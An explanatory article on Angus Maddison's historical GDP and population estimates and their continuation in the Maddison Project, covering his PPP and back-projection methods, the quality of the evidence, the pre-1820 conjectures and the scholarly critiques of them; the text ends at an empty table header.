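# Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates and the Maddison Project Database

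## How Maddison measured past output, and his figures from 1820 onward

Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates cover the population and economic output of the world's countries and regions from the year 1 to the early twenty-first century. Maddison (1926–2010), a British economist, compiled them over about five decades. Since 2010 a group of economic historians has continued his work in the Maddison Project Database. Most charts of world income over several centuries use one version or the other. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation known for its animated charts of world development, called his work "completely invaluable" to its own long series of GDP and income in an obituary note, *Angus Maddison has passed away* (2010).

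People rely heavily on Maddison's figures because there are few alternatives. The Penn World Tables, a standard academic dataset for comparing incomes between countries, start in 1950. A researcher who wants to compare India with Britain in 1870, on a scale that also covers most of the world, has usually had to start from Maddison. The figures vary in quality, though, and Maddison himself warned that those for years before 1820 have weaker documentation and involve more conjecture.

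### How the dataset grew

In his autobiography, *Confessions of a Chiffrephile* (1994), Maddison traced his interest in the subject to his wartime reading. At 13 he read Keynes's *How to Pay for the War*, and then Colin Clark's *Conditions of Economic Progress*, which measured the economies of many countries. In January 1953 he joined the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in Paris, which Western European governments had set up to manage recovery under the Marshall Plan and which became the OECD in 1961. One of his superiors there, Milton Gilbert, had helped design the official US national accounts and had begun a series comparing what different currencies could buy. Maddison's first book, *Economic Growth in the West* (1964), used the same kind of accounting evidence to study Western countries back to 1870.

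Maddison could go back that far because other scholars had already worked on single countries. The central figure was Simon Kuznets, who created official US income accounts in 1934 and then extended them back in time in five monographs. In his source notes, *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison credits Kuznets with persuading researchers that such work was feasible and encouraging comparable studies for Australia, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Economists call the results historical national accounts, which are reconstructions of past GDP from surviving records of output, spending or income. Maddison did some of this work himself, but his larger contribution was to collect everyone's series and put them on one scale.

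Maddison held a chair at the University of Groningen from 1978 to 1997, and the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Angus Maddison 1926–2010* lists him among the centre's founders. His *Monitoring the World Economy* (1995) extended his 1989 book and covered 1820 to 1992. Its 56 countries accounted for 93% of world output and 87% of world population, according to the OECD's foreword to *The World Economy*. The 1995 book also included a rough world total back to 1500 for perspective, as the OECD's *World Population, GDP and GDP Per Capita Before 1820* records. His 2001 and 2003 volumes took the estimates back two thousand years, and *Contours of the World Economy* (2007) was his last full statement.

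### GDP and the 1990 international dollar

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP per capita is that value divided by population. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up incomes (wages, rents, profits and interest), spending on final goods and services, or each industry's output minus its purchases from other industries. For the distant past, none of these methods has complete data. Bolt and van Zanden, two of the economic historians who later updated Maddison's dataset, compare the historian's task to assembling a jigsaw with missing pieces, using tax records, trade statistics, production censuses, wages and prices.

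Two adjustments make such figures comparable. The first removes the effect of price changes over time. If a country's output doubles in money terms while its prices also double, it has produced nothing extra, so economists value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. Growth measured in these constant prices is growth in the volume of output.

The other adjustment is for price differences between countries, because comparing incomes at market exchange rates is misleading. For example, a rich country might use dollars and a poor one pesos, with only two products in each. A shirt costs 20 dollars in the rich country and 200 pesos in the poor one, while a haircut costs 20 dollars and 50 pesos. Merchants can ship shirts, so trade pulls the exchange rate towards the ratio of shirt prices, 10 pesos to the dollar. They can't ship haircuts, which stay cheap where wages are low. If the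 average person in the rich country gets 500 shirts and 500 haircuts a year, these are worth 20,000 dollars. If the average person in the poor country gets 100 of each, these are worth 25,000 pesos, or 2,500 dollars at the exchange rate. That is an eighth of the rich country's income, even though people in the poor country get a fifth as many shirts and haircuts.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate that removes this error. One shirt and one haircut together cost 40 dollars or 250 pesos, so 6.25 pesos buy as much as one dollar. At that rate, the 25,000 pesos convert to 4,000 dollars, which gives the correct ratio of one fifth.

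The International Comparison Programme (ICP), which collects the prices behind modern PPPs, uses more than 2,000 items in 200 categories of spending. Maddison used 1990 as his benchmark, the year for which he compared countries directly, and combined the prices by the Geary–Khamis method. This method values every country's output at the same set of average prices. Countries that use more of a product have more influence on its average price. The method gives results in 1990 international dollars, a unit scaled so that US output has the same value as in ordinary dollars.

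Even for 1990, the price evidence had gaps. Bolt and van Zanden count 43 countries, with almost 80% of world GDP, for which Maddison's final estimates were based on ICP surveys or their equivalent. For another 113 countries, he relied on the Penn World Tables and proxy measures. Some of the PPPs for these countries came from cost-of-living figures for expatriates and diplomats, whose purchases were unlike those of the average resident.

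### Back-projection

Maddison did not measure what a British or Japanese income would buy in 1820. He started from each country's level in 1990 and worked backwards. The OECD's *The World Economy, 1950–2001* names the three ingredients: a population series, a series for the volume of GDP in the country's own constant prices, and a PPP converter. The converter fixes the level of GDP per capita in 1990. The other two series give its growth in each earlier year. If y is GDP per capita and g is its growth between year t−1 and year t, then

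y(t−1) = y(t) / (1 + g)

and repeating the division, with the growth rate for each year in turn, carries the level back as far as the growth series goes. Every later change in relative incomes is thereby undone one year at a time.

For Britain, for example, the chain gives 4,492 international dollars per person in 1900, and Maddison's average growth rate for 1820–1900 is 1.22% a year. Dividing 4,492 by 1.0122 eighty times gives about 1,700 dollars for 1820. His table has 1,706, and the small difference comes from rounding the growth rate. The table's figure also matches his 1820 totals for Britain, which are 36,232 million dollars of output and 21.2 million people.

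If the growth rate is raised by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.42%, dividing eighty times gives an 1820 level of about 1,450 dollars, some 15% lower. For a given 1900 level, faster growth implies a poorer starting point. Historians can easily disagree by 0.2 points about nineteenth-century growth. In 2000, Leandro Prados de la Escosura estimated past price levels by statistical inference, without using growth series, and his British figures imply the same 1.42% growth. He also put Britain's 1900 level lower than Maddison did. Together, the two differences reduce his 1820 level to 1,213 dollars, less than three quarters of Maddison's.

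An error in the 1990 benchmark behaves differently. It shifts a country's whole series up or down by the same percentage and leaves its growth rate untouched. Comparisons between countries suffer from it, while the history of one country's growth does not. (Whether 1990 prices suit comparisons in the distant past is a separate dispute, which later releases of the data reopened.)

Maddison's method also allows growth records to be used to test claims about past incomes. The historian Susan Hanley argued that physical well-being in Japan in the 1860s was at least as high as in nineteenth-century England. Maddison replied that income per person had risen 28-fold in Japan and 6-fold in Britain since 1870, and that the two countries were at about the same level in 2001. If their incomes had also been equal in 1870, Japan would have been more than four times as rich as Britain by 2001. His own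 estimates for 1870 are 737 dollars for Japan and 3,190 for Britain. The argument does not settle how well people lived, because health and diet can diverge from income. But equal incomes in 1870 would require a very large error in one of the better-documented growth records.

Maddison's growth estimates can be tested directly where someone has compared two countries' prices at two distant dates, because the change in the gap between the countries should match the difference in their growth. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* cites Yasushi Toda, who matched 46 consumer items in Japanese and Russian cities for 1913 and 110 items for 1975–76. Toda found that Japanese consumption was below Russian in 1913 and well above it in 1975–76, and the implied difference in growth was very close to Maddison's. Stephen Broadberry rebuilt the comparison between Britain and the United States for 1870–1990 sector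 by sector, with weights from 1937 instead of 1990, and his results were also compatible with Maddison's. Both studies support the method, but they cover countries with usable statistics and go back no further than 1870.

### The evidence for 1820 to 1950

The estimates therefore depend on the growth series, which vary greatly in quality. Only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and Maddison judged none of those estimates suitable. He instead used official series that statistical offices compiled retrospectively: Austria from 1830, Norway from 1865, the Netherlands from 1913, Canada from 1926 and the United States from 1929.

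Most of the rest came from scholars. Kazushi Ohkawa organised a 14-volume study of Japanese growth, and Riitta Hjerppe supervised 13 volumes on Finland. Svend Aage Hansen estimated Denmark's annual GDP back to 1818, and Olle Krantz did the same for Sweden back to 1800. Such estimates kept changing, and between the 2001 and 2003 volumes alone Maddison replaced his series for Spain from 1850 and for the Netherlands from 1820, along with many in Asia.

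Maddison used proxies where nobody had reconstructed output. For Bulgaria, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia between 1870 and the 1920s, he took estimates by David Good and Tongshu Ma. Their approach descends from a shortcut that Wilfred Beckerman devised in the 1960s to compare income levels between countries. Beckerman found indicators that move with income where both are known, then used them to infer income where only the indicators are available. Nick Crafts was the first to apply this method across time. Before 1914 the territory of these four countries lay within the Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman, Russian and German empires, so even population figures for the present countries are too rough to give year by year. Maddison's estimates for Iran, Iraq, Arabia, Lebanon and the Caribbean also rely on proxies for the whole period from 1820 to 1950.

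Africa is the extreme case, since *Contours* reports that none of Maddison's GDP estimates for the continent in 1820 or 1870 rested on country evidence. The earliest African reconstruction in his 2003 list of new and revised series, for Algeria, begins in 1880, and every African entry before that date is a proxy. He gave no annual figures for the continent before 1950.

Bolt and van Zanden have graded the evidence by region. Grade 1 covers work by official statistical agencies, and grade 2 covers historical research that uses the same sources and methods as those agencies. Grade 3 covers historical research based on indirect data, and grade 4 covers estimates based on assorted proxies.

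| Region | 1820 | 1870 | 1920 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| East Asia | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

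They call the grades subjective. They also graded the dataset after other scholars had improved it, so Maddison's own version deserves no higher grades. The grade of 1 that every region gets for 1950 is generous to sub-Saharan Africa, where they describe the statistics as comparatively weak for the rest of the century. No region gets better than a 3 for 1820, the year from which so many charts begin. India alone makes up 16% of Maddison's world GDP for that year, and its region gets a 4.

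### Income per person since 1820

Dividing Maddison's 2003 totals for output by those for population gives these levels, in 1990 international dollars per person:

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 1,204 | 1,960 | 3,458 | 4,579 | 19,256 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 1,202 | 2,419 | 5,233 | 9,268 | 26,943 |
| Japan | 669 | 737 | 1,387 | 1,921 | 20,683 |
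| China | 600 | 530 | 552 | 439 | 3,583 |
| India | 533 | 533 | 673 | 619 | 1,957 |
| Africa | 420 | 500 | 637 | 894 | 1,489 |
| World | 667 | 875 | 1,525 | 2,111 | 6,049 |

The income gap between regions widened as incomes rose. Western Europe had about three times Africa's income per person in 1820 and thirteen times in 2001. China was poorer in 1950 than in 1820, and most of its growth came in the last few decades of the table. The world average grew by about 0.5% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.3% from 1870 to 1913, 0.9% from 1913 to 1950, a period that included both world wars, 2.9% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.4% after that.

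Maddison's main finding for the period is that growth sped up sharply after 1820. World income per person grew by 0.05% a year between 1500 and 1820, a rate at which it would double in about 1,400 years. Between 1820 and 2003 it grew by about 1.25% a year, doubling roughly every 56 years. The earlier rate is based on much weaker evidence, but even a large error in the 1820 figure would change the later one only modestly. If average income in 1820 was really 1,000 dollars, 50% more than Maddison estimated, growth from then to 2001 would still be 1.0% a year.

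## How Maddison filled in the years 1 to 1820

In *The World Economy* (2001), Maddison worked backwards from his 1820 figures by the same method to cover earlier centuries. Where he had no evidence on income, he supplied his own estimate, because a world total requires a figure for every region. He produced figures for only six reference years: 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. He revised the results in 2003 and again in *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), where the largest change concerned the Roman Empire.

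### Population

Population is the best documented part of the early estimates. It also matters most, because income per person changed so slowly that most growth in output came from population growth.

Scandinavia and Spain have censuses from the eighteenth century, and most other western European countries have them from the early nineteenth. For earlier dates, demographers reconstruct populations from records of baptisms, marriages and burials. The Cambridge Group for the History of Population and Family Structure did this for England, year by year, back to 1541. Japan has national surveys at six-year intervals from 1721. The surveys left out samurai households, the imperial nobility and outcastes, and undercounted women and young children, but historians can adjust for this. Chinese officials kept population registers for more than 2,000 years to work out how much tax they could collect,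 and also recorded cultivated land and harvests.

Maddison filled the gaps in his population data with figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population history. He used it mainly for small countries after 1500 and for much of the world before then. He considered it more detailed and better documented than the alternatives, and it used 1975 borders, which mostly matched his own. The African population totals he published in 2001 come directly from the atlas for the years up to 1700.

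Rival estimates show how uncertain even this part is. For world population at the start of the first century, McEvedy and Jones estimate 169 million, while the midpoint of the demographer John Durand's range is 297 million. Maddison's 2001 figure is 231 million, well above that of McEvedy and Jones mainly because he used other sources for Asia, including a study of the Chinese registers for the year 2. The estimates for 1500 are closer together, from 424 to 484 million, but they still differ widely for some regions, such as Africa, where they run from 46 to 87 million.

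Scholars disagree most about the population of the Americas before the Spanish conquest. Ángel Rosenblat put the population of Mexico at 4.5 million. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook, of the Berkeley school, put central Mexico alone at 25 million and assumed that 95% of the indigenous population had disappeared between 1519 and 1605. Maddison objected that, on these figures, central Mexico would not have recovered until 1970, even though the Spanish had brought ploughs, metal tools, livestock and wheeled vehicles. He contrasted this with Europe, which lost about a third of its people to the Black Death but recovered within a century with almost no change in technology. He used 7.5 million, the midpoint of a range that another critic of the Berkeley school had suggested, and assumed that the population had fallen by two thirds by 1600.

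### Income in Europe

The estimates of income per person rest on much less evidence. The table gives Maddison's 2007 estimates in 1990 international dollars, with the main basis for each region's figures before 1820.

| Region | 1 | 1000 | 1500 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 576 | 427 | 771 | Output studies for some countries after 1500, urban shares, assumed growth rates |
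| Eastern Europe | 412 | 400 | 496 | Assumed growth rate after 1500 |
| Area of the former USSR | 400 | 400 | 499 | Assumed growth rate after 1500 |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 400 | 400 | 400 | Assumed subsistence floor |
| Latin America | 400 | 400 | 416 | Assumed floor, slightly more for Mexico |
| China | 450 | 450 | 600 | Land and crop records, assumed levels |
| India | 450 | 450 | 550 | Assumed levels |
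| Japan | 400 | 425 | 500 | Cereal output after 1600, assumed levels before |
| Africa | 472 | 425 | 414 | Assumed levels, Roman estimate for the north in year 1 |

Western Europe has the most evidence. Historians had estimated output in Holland, Flanders and Brabant, Castile, and Britain for at least part of the period between 1500 and 1820, and Maddison used their growth rates.

He also used the share of people living in towns of more than 10,000 inhabitants as a proxy. Townspeople do not grow their own food, so a rising urban share indicates that farmers are producing a larger surplus and more people work outside agriculture. In the year 1000, Europe had four towns of that size and an urban share close to zero, against 3% in China. By 1800, the share was 10.6% in western Europe and 3.8% in China. In 2001 Maddison wrote that he had inferred the difference in progress between China and Europe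 from these changes. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* more cautiously describes the urban shares as support for other evidence.

The urban share is a poor guide to the level of income. Japan's was 12.3% in 1800, higher than western Europe's, yet Maddison's income figure for Japan in 1820 is little more than half the western European one. Japan's government required nobles and their retainers to live in the capital, a policy that can produce large towns without a rich countryside.

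For other countries, Maddison assumed a growth rate. In a review of the 2001 book, the economist Brezis (2001) cited Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden as a case of "simply guessing". Maddison assumed that income per person in all four grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820, which multiplies it by 1.72. Dividing Sweden's 1820 income of 1,198 dollars by 1.72 gives about 696 dollars for 1500, and his table has 695. The 1500 estimate for each of the four countries is 58% of its 1820 income, regardless of what happened there in between.

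Maddison gave historical reasons for some of his assumptions. In 2003 he assumed that French income per person stayed flat in the second half of the seventeenth century, citing the hunger crises and almost continuous warfare that two writers of the time, Boisguilbert and Vauban, had described.

For eastern Europe he assumed growth of 0.1% a year, so his estimates for earlier years depended on his figure for 1820. In his 2003 revisions, new proxies for the nineteenth century raised his estimate of the region's income in 1820 from 636 to 683 dollars. Because he kept the same growth rate for the earlier period, his figure for 1500 also rose, from 462 to 496, although he had no new evidence about 1500. For western Asia, new work by the economic historian Şevket Pamuk led him to raise the level for 1820, but he kept the figures for 1700 and earlier, which made the region's growth in the eighteenth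 century faster. The evidence for the earlier centuries did not determine whether he should keep the growth rate or the earlier income levels.

### Income in the rest of the world

Maddison put Chinese income per person at 450 dollars until about the year 1000, rising by a third under the Song dynasty and then staying at 600 from 1300 to 1820. Dwight Perkins had used land and crop registers to study Chinese output from the late fourteenth century, and found that grain production roughly kept pace with population growth. This gives some support for a constant income, at least for food, but does not establish the level of 600 dollars, which depends on projecting backward from 1990.

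India has no comparable registers. Estimates of its population in 1600 range from 100 million to about 145 million, and historians derived nearly all of them from how much the cultivated land could produce. Maddison acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, since assumptions about Indian output affect the population estimate and vice versa. He averaged two of the estimates to get 135 million people, and estimated GDP per person at 550 dollars in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

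Maddison used the subsistence floor of 400 dollars, which later critics disputed, for the peoples of the Americas and Australia before European settlement. He raised it to 425 for Mexico in 1500. For the period after the conquests, he built averages from estimates for separate groups. In the territory of the present United States in 1700, he counted a million people, of whom 750,000 were indigenous. His average of 527 dollars implies about 900 dollars for each of the other 250,000, European settlers and enslaved Africans together. The average had risen by almost a third since 1600, although the assumed income of the indigenous majority had not changed. He used a breakdown of Mexico's population in 1825 in a similar way. Of 6.8 million people, 3.7 million were rural Indians, 1.9 million were of mixed descent or had adopted town life, and most of the rest were of Spanish descent.

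Africa has the least evidence. In *The World Economy*, the OECD edition that combines his 2001 and 2003 books, Maddison calls his statements about African income "conjectures". He started from the broad features of the continent's history, especially the difference between the lands north of the Sahara and the rest. He assigned higher figures to Egypt and its neighbours, and 400 dollars or a little more to most of the land to the south. The continental average stays between 414 and 425 dollars in every reference year from 1000 to 1820. Assuming near-subsistence incomes throughout produces a flat average like this, so it is not evidence that African incomes stagnated.

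### The Roman Empire in 14 CE

Maddison's Roman figures are his most elaborate estimates for any date before 1500. He built them on a 1984 article by the economist Raymond Goldsmith about the empire in 14 CE, the year Augustus died.

Goldsmith estimated Roman income in two ways. On the spending side, he estimated how much wheat a person ate and what it cost, then scaled the sum up to cover other food, other goods and the state. On the income side, he multiplied a typical daily wage by the likely number of working days and the share of people who worked. He settled on about 380 sesterces per person a year. For an empire of 55 million people, that gave a GDP of 20.9 billion sesterces.

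Converting sesterces into 1990 dollars requires a link between the two. Goldsmith provided one by comparing his estimate of Roman income with an estimate of English income in 1688 by Gregory King, an English herald and statistician. By this comparison, average Roman income was about two fifths of the English level. Maddison put the English level at roughly 1,400 dollars, which implies a Roman figure of 560 dollars, close to the 570 he adopted for the Roman Empire.

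Maddison kept Goldsmith's average of 380 sesterces per person but cut the population from 55 million to 44 million. This lowered total output by a fifth, to 16.7 billion sesterces, or about 25 billion dollars.

His other change was to divide this output among the provinces. Italians paid no land tax, and they received tribute, rents and slaves from the territories Rome had conquered, so Maddison gave peninsular Italy 857 dollars per person. He gave Egypt 600, Greece 550, and the provinces along the Danube the least, about 425. If 7 million of the 44 million people lived in the peninsula, the other 37 million must have averaged about 515 dollars to match his total. That would make Italy two thirds richer than the rest of the empire.

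Italy was plausibly richer, but the size of the gap is a judgement because no surviving account records income by province. The average of 570 is somewhat more reliable, though it still depends on a few wheat prices and wages and on a single comparison across sixteen centuries. Lo Cascio and Malanima (2011) later estimated Roman income themselves and found it no different from that of other pre-modern farming economies.

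Maddison's work on the Roman Empire changed his estimates for year 1 considerably. His 2003 estimate for western Europe was 450 dollars per person, the same as for China. His 2007 estimate was 576, because Italy carries so much weight in the region's total. The figure for Africa rose from 430 to 472, since Egypt and the rest of the northern coast belonged to the empire or its client kingdoms. The world average rose only from 445 to 467.

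Maddison's newer estimates also show a larger decline in Western European income after Rome. Income falls by 26% between year 1 and 1000, from 576 to 427 dollars, compared with 11% in the older version, from 450 to 400 dollars. Most of the difference comes from his higher estimate for year 1.

### World totals

Adding up the regions gives these world figures in *Contours*, with GDP in 1990 international dollars:

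| | 1 | 1000 | 1500 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 226 | 267 | 438 | 1,042 |
| GDP (billions) | 105 | 120 | 248 | 695 |
| GDP per capita | 467 | 450 | 566 | 667 |

For years 1 and 1000, Maddison's world GDP is very nearly population multiplied by a constant, so a chart of world GDP over the first millennium is in effect a chart of world population. Multiplying the population figures by 460 dollars per person gives 104 billion dollars for year 1 and 123 billion for 1000, both within about 2% of Maddison's totals.

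Uncertainty about population makes the GDP estimates uncertain too. At 460 dollars per person, world GDP in year 1 would be 78 billion dollars with McEvedy and Jones's population of 169 million, and about 136 billion with Durand's 297 million. The total for 1500 also depends on the disputed population of the Americas. Borah suggested at least 100 million, against Maddison's 20 million. Another 80 million people at 400 dollars each would raise world GDP by 32 billion dollars, or 13%, and lower the world's average income from 566 to about 541 dollars.

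By 1500, a constant 460 dollars per person no longer reproduces Maddison's world total, because it would give only 202 billion dollars. Western Europe, China and India account for nearly nine tenths of the output above what a uniform 450 dollars per person would give. Output studies and urban population shares give some support to the European increase. For China and India, where almost half of the world's people lived, Maddison set output per person in round numbers.

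### Why Maddison published conjectures

Brezis asked whether anyone should publish such data. Economic historians had long known how fragile early figures were, she argued, but the new users were growth theorists, who would test their models on whatever numbers they could find and could quickly reach flawed conclusions. She also worried that a first guess might influence every later one, even after many corrections, and proposed that the OECD bring together specialists on each period to publish a common estimate. Still, if someone was going to create the data, she preferred that Maddison do it, partly because he explained how he filled the gaps.

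Maddison defended his early estimates mainly by pointing to that openness. He wrote that they were not "a product of fantasy", and he thought that numbers had an advantage over verbal history because people could contest them more easily. Other historians can try to disprove a figure such as 427 dollars, and may find better evidence in doing so, but they can check little in a statement that medieval Europe was poor. For Maddison this held only if the author described the sources, proxies and procedures clearly enough for a dissenting reader to reject one part and substitute another. His assumptions for Sweden meet that condition. A reader who thinks that Swedish income grew by 0.1% a year before 1820, instead of 0.17%, can repeat the division and get 870 dollars for 1500 instead of 695.

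## Objections to the figures before 1820, and the evidence gathered since

Later scholars replaced many of Maddison's early figures, as he had invited them to do. They argued about the subsistence floor of 400 dollars, how fast western Europe grew before 1820, and whether parts of Asia were as rich as Europe around 1800. New estimates based on records of the time suggest that many early societies were well above the floor and that Europe grew more slowly than he thought. They also support his view that western Europe was far richer than China by 1820.

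### The subsistence floor

The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a review of *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, called all the figures before 1820 "fictions". Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* quotes a longer version of the review, in which he said they were "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Clark pointed out that 26 of the 27 incomes Maddison gave for the year 1000 lie between 400 and 450 dollars. Because the estimates start nearly every society at an assumed minimum income and put most above it by 1820, they necessarily show growth in between. Clark noted that with a minimum of 700 dollars, they would show no growth from year 1 to 1820.

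The arithmetic is right, because Maddison's world average for 1820 is only 667 dollars. But a floor of 700 dollars would also contradict his figures for 1820, since regions with 86% of the world's people averaged less than that in his 2003 tables. A floor that high is possible only if his back-projections from 1990 are too low for most of the world. Clark accepted this, and called even the later figures "highly suspect".

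Clark also complained that Maddison never explained why he chose 400 dollars. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021), Broadberry traces the number to the World Bank's poverty standard for 1990, which put bare subsistence at one dollar a day, or 365 dollars a year. Every society has some rich people, so the average must be a little higher.

To test whether anyone could live on 400 dollars a year, Clark converted it into bread. A kilogram of white bread cost 1.55 dollars in the United States in 1990, so he calculated that 400 dollars would buy 0.75 kilograms a day, or 1,500 kilocalories. The correct figures are 0.71 kilograms and, at his rate, about 1,400 kilocalories, which slightly strengthens his case. The 400 dollars would also have to cover clothing, fuel and shelter, and the poorest would get less than this average.

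Clark compared this with anthropologists' records of surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators, whose median food consumption is 2,340 kilocalories per person a day. That many calories of bread would cost about 660 dollars a year, well above Maddison's floor. Clark put the value at 800 dollars or more because many of the calories came from meat, but this higher figure depends on pricing hunted game as if someone had bought it. The evidence is directly relevant to the Americas and Australia before European settlement, where Maddison applied the floor to peoples who lived in similar ways.

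Heights are weaker evidence. Indian men averaged 162 cm around 1820, while the median for societies in the year 1000 and earlier is 166 cm. Clark inferred that people in those societies can't have been poorer than Indians in 1820, whose GDP per person Maddison put at 533 dollars. But men in Mesolithic and Neolithic Europe averaged 169 cm, and Englishmen around 1820 averaged 168 cm. By the same reasoning, those early Europeans would have been richer than the English of 1820, who had about 1,900 dollars per person. Disease and the kind of food people eat also affect height, so a gap of a few centimetres can't establish whether incomes differed by a few hundred dollars.

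Clark's last test used wages. He assumed that 40% of people worked, each for 300 days a year at the unskilled rate, and that wages made up 70% of national income. An income of 400 dollars per person then implies a daily wage of

400 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 300) = 2.33 dollars

or about 1.5 kilograms of bread. English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kilograms a day in 1209 and 9 kilograms in the 1440s.

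Maddison never put late medieval England at the floor, though. His figure for the United Kingdom in 1500 is 714 dollars. If we reverse Clark's formula, a wage of 9 kilograms gives about 2,400 dollars per person, which is more than Maddison's figure for 1820. That result assumes 300 working days a year. With 150 days, the same wage gives 1,200 dollars, close to the level that historians later estimated from records of English output. On either assumption, Maddison's figure for 1500 looks too low.

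Bolt and van Zanden, who took over the dataset, instead lowered the subsistence floor to 250 to 300 dollars in *The First Update of the Maddison Project* (2013). At Clark's bread price, that buys 900 to 1,060 kilocalories a day, too little to keep a population alive. Either their floor is too low or wheat bread is the wrong measure, since poor people often ate cheaper grains. But they agreed with Clark on the more important point, that many pre-industrial societies had incomes far above subsistence.

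### The Maddison Project and its first release

A group of Maddison's close colleagues started the Maddison Project in March 2010 and held its first conference in Amsterdam that November. They thought no single person still had the authority, expertise and determination to do the work alone, so specialists on different regions and periods shared it. Their first release, in 2013, kept Maddison's figures except where someone had better information, which led them to change many of the figures for years before 1820 and all of those for years before 1600.

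The release also coloured each number by how researchers had obtained it, using four categories that ranged from black for official statistics to red for guesses. The regional grades for 1820 to 1950 are based on the same categories. The group had considered publishing margins of error instead, but decided that these would look more objective than they were. The colours are an imperfect guide to quality, because a careful historical estimate can be better than a weak official one.

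For the Roman Empire, Bolt and van Zanden adopted an average of about 700 dollars per person in the release, compared with Maddison's 570. They relied on work by Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen, who gave a range of 600 to 800, and rejected Lo Cascio and Malanima's estimate of up to 1,000 dollars as too high. They put Italy at 800 dollars, Greece, Egypt, Iraq and Turkey at 700, and France, Belgium and Spain at 600. The gaps between regions are smaller than Maddison's because GDP measures what a region produces. Grain that Egyptians grew and paid to Rome in tax counts as Egyptian output, even though it raised Italian incomes.

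Other early estimates also lie well above 400 dollars. The release estimates 920 dollars for Iraq and 730 dollars for Egypt around the year 730, and 600 dollars for Byzantium in the year 1000. Japan is the exception, at 402 dollars in 730, and Bolt and van Zanden suspected that this was too low. But the estimates come from societies that kept written records, and these probably had more towns, trade and taxes than those that left none. The new figures refute the idea that nearly everyone lived near the floor in the year 1000, but they are not enough to calculate a reliable world average.

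For the future United States, the release raised income per person in 1700 from Maddison's 527 dollars to 900. Maddison's average includes the indigenous majority, and it implies almost exactly 900 dollars for settlers and enslaved Africans alone. The increase therefore probably reflects a change in who is counted more than any new evidence of prosperity.

The Dutch Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, had an even higher figure, 1,703 dollars in 1700. Its economy depended on slavery and export farming, and because it imported workers, it had unusually few children and old people for its output. With a normal mix of ages and sexes, its population would have been almost twice as large. GDP per capita in such a colony is a poor measure of how most of its people lived.

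### Growth in western Europe before 1820

Maddison estimated that western European income rose slowly from the eleventh century and faster after 1820. His opponents held a broadly Malthusian view, in which population growth used up any gain in output and kept average income from rising for long. In *The West and the Rest in the World Economy* (2008), Maddison presented the argument as a choice between these two interpretations.

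The main evidence against Maddison's estimates came from wages. In the 1950s, Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins found that the real wages of building workers in southern England fell by 60% between 1500 and 1800. Giovanni Federico and Paolo Malanima later found a fall of nearly 50% in northern and central Italy over the same period, while Maddison put Italian income per person at 1,100 dollars in 1500, 1600 and 1700. Federico (2002), in *The world economy 0–2000 AD*, and van Zanden (2001) were among those who argued that European growth before 1800 was slow.

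Maddison answered that builders' wages do not measure national income. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* lists the gaps in the English data. Building workers made up about 5% of the workforce in 1700. Phelps Brown and Hopkins had no wage estimates for 82 of the years between 1500 and 1800, and they had daily rates but not the number of days worked. More than half of the workforce was in agriculture, where most people ate food they produced themselves, so rising food prices hurt them less. Maddison also cited Jan de Vries, whose studies of household inventories in England, the Netherlands and colonial America showed that almost every generation after the mid-seventeenth century left more and better possessions than the one before.

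Estimates of daily wages and GDP per capita can both be right if people worked more days. A family whose daily wage falls by a fifth earns the same if it works a quarter more days. Broadberry and his colleagues found that a long increase in working days explains most of the difference between flat English real wages and rising output from 1270 to 1870. Clark had objected that there was little direct evidence for such an increase. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf provided some in 2019 by comparing daily wages with the annual pay in long-term contracts.

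For England, historians can also estimate GDP by adding up output, without using wages. Broadberry's team used manorial accounts, inventories of dead farmers' property and later farm accounts to estimate the land under each crop, the yield per acre and the number of animals. For industry they used sources such as customs records for wool and tax receipts for tin. Van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen did similar work for Holland from 1510. Their figures for 1347 to 1510 are based on fewer records, and they called this earlier series only a "likely 'scenario'".

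Italy, Spain and Sweden have less complete records, so historians there estimate farm output from the demand for food. In Robert Allen's version, food consumption per person, c, depends on the price of food, P(A), the price of other goods, P(N), and income per person, y, all adjusted for the general price level P:

ln c = a − 0.6 ln(P(A)/P) + 0.1 ln(P(N)/P) + 0.5 ln y

Here a is a constant. If income rises by 10% and prices stay the same, people eat about 5% more. Multiplying food consumption per person by population gives farm output, assuming the country grows what it eats. To get total output, historians then divide farm output by one minus the non-farm share of output, which they estimate using the share of people living in towns. If farm output is 100, total output is 111 with an urban share of 10%, and 125 with an urban share of 20%.

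Clark's evidence from English wills shows that the urban share can be a very poor guide to how many people worked outside farming. Only 3.5% of the English lived in towns around 1570, but 40% of men worked outside farming and other primary industries, most of them in the countryside. By 1800 the urban share was almost six times as high, but the share of men working outside primary industries had risen only to 54%. Some researchers adjust for the higher productivity of non-farm work, but this doesn't account for rural industry. The Italian and Spanish series are therefore less secure than the English one.

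The 2013 release gives these figures, in 1990 international dollars per person:

| | 1348 | 1400 | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
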